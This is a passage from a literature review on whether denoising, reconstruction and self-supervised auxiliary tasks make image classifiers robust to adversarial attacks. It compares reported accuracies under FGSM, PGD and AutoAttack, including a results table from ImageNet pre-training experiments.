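Adding a training cost leaves the classifier unchanged at test time, so this approach is the closest relative of the ladder network. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) ran an influential experiment with an auxiliary task other than denoising. In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, they rotated images by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the network to identify the rotation as well as the class. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8 levels, adding this task to PGD training raised accuracy under a 100-step attack from 44.8% to 50.4%. Clean accuracy fell slightly, from 84.2% to 83.5%, so the gain was not due to better classification of clean images.

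The auxiliary task was added to adversarial training, and its loss also used attacked images. It improved results by only 1.2 points when combined with TRADES, a stronger form of adversarial training. *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* found that adding a self-supervised loss helped at small perturbation budgets but could reduce robustness at larger ones. Neither result suggests that an auxiliary task can replace the search for adversarial perturbations.

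Decoders attached to classifiers have done worse. *β-Variational Classifiers Under Attack* (2020) trained a classifier together with a decoder that reconstructs the image, on MNIST and on small pictures of clothing, and found no gain in robustness. When an attack made the classifier label a zero as a six, the decoder produced something like a six, evidently because a decoder that works from the same corrupted features cannot correct them. The poor match between the reconstruction and the input did help to detect attacks.

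You, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested denoising as a training cost most directly, in *Beyond Pretrained Features*. They pre-trained two networks on ImageNet with the same design and training schedule, one by hiding patches and the other by adding Gaussian noise, and then fine-tuned each with labels. They attacked both with an L∞ budget of 4 levels. They also tried running the pre-trained denoiser before the classifier.

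| Pre-training task and defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden patches, no defence | 83.05% | 28.29% | 0.25% | 0.00% |
| Denoising, no defence | 82.58% | 31.66% | 0.31% | 0.00% |
| Denoising, denoiser kept, less noise | 78.68% | 53.66% | 34.61% | 23.24% |
| Denoising, denoiser kept, more noise | 70.69% | 53.12% | 39.82% | 33.70% |
| Hidden patches, adversarial training | 69.67% | 51.80% | 39.65% | 34.56% |

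Using denoising as a training cost reduced FGSM errors by 3.4 percentage points compared with another reconstruction task, but gave practically no protection against PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have suggested a modest success. The comparison does not show how either network would compare with one that had no pre-training, but accuracy under PGD was below 1% for both, so neither task can have contributed much real robustness.

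Keeping the denoiser made a far larger difference, and with more noise the defence roughly matched adversarial training. The reported robustness is probably too high. You et al. used the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised defences, but they ran PGD for only ten steps, and Lee and Kim's longer attack had sharply cut the accuracy of similar defences.

Adding attacks to the reconstruction task improves robustness somewhat. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (2023) searched without labels for image changes that made hidden patches harder to reconstruct, and trained on the changed images. This improved accuracy under PGD, but only slightly under AutoAttack. *AEMIM* (2024) pre-trained in a similar way with one or two attack steps. Its networks were slightly better than an ordinary masked autoencoder under FGSM and clearly better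 under 20-step PGD, but worse than adversarially trained networks.

One reason for these limits is that a change that spoils a reconstruction does not necessarily change the class. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation* (2025) proves that an autoencoder can reconstruct attacked images almost perfectly while the classifier that uses it remains easy to attack. It proposes penalising changes in the features directly, as the contrastive methods do.

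Some recent work on masked autoencoders does not test adversarial attacks. In *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*, Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026) found that a fine-tuned masked autoencoder kept its accuracy under a wide range of blur and when they hid the patches it relied on most. Hiding those patches is a harder test than hiding random ones, but it does not search for the small change to the image that would do the most harm, as an adversarial attack does.

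No study of a denoising or reconstruction cost since 2019 appears to have repeated Shinoda's comparison of error under attack at several label counts. You's group fine-tuned on all the ImageNet labels, and Hendrycks and colleagues used all the CIFAR-10 labels in their attack tests. Hendrycks and colleagues did vary the share of training labels known to be correct, but in a separate experiment on wrong labels, without attacks. There, the rotation task reduced average clean error by 5.6 points when no labels were known to be correct, 4.1 points when 5% were, and 2.0 points when 10% were.
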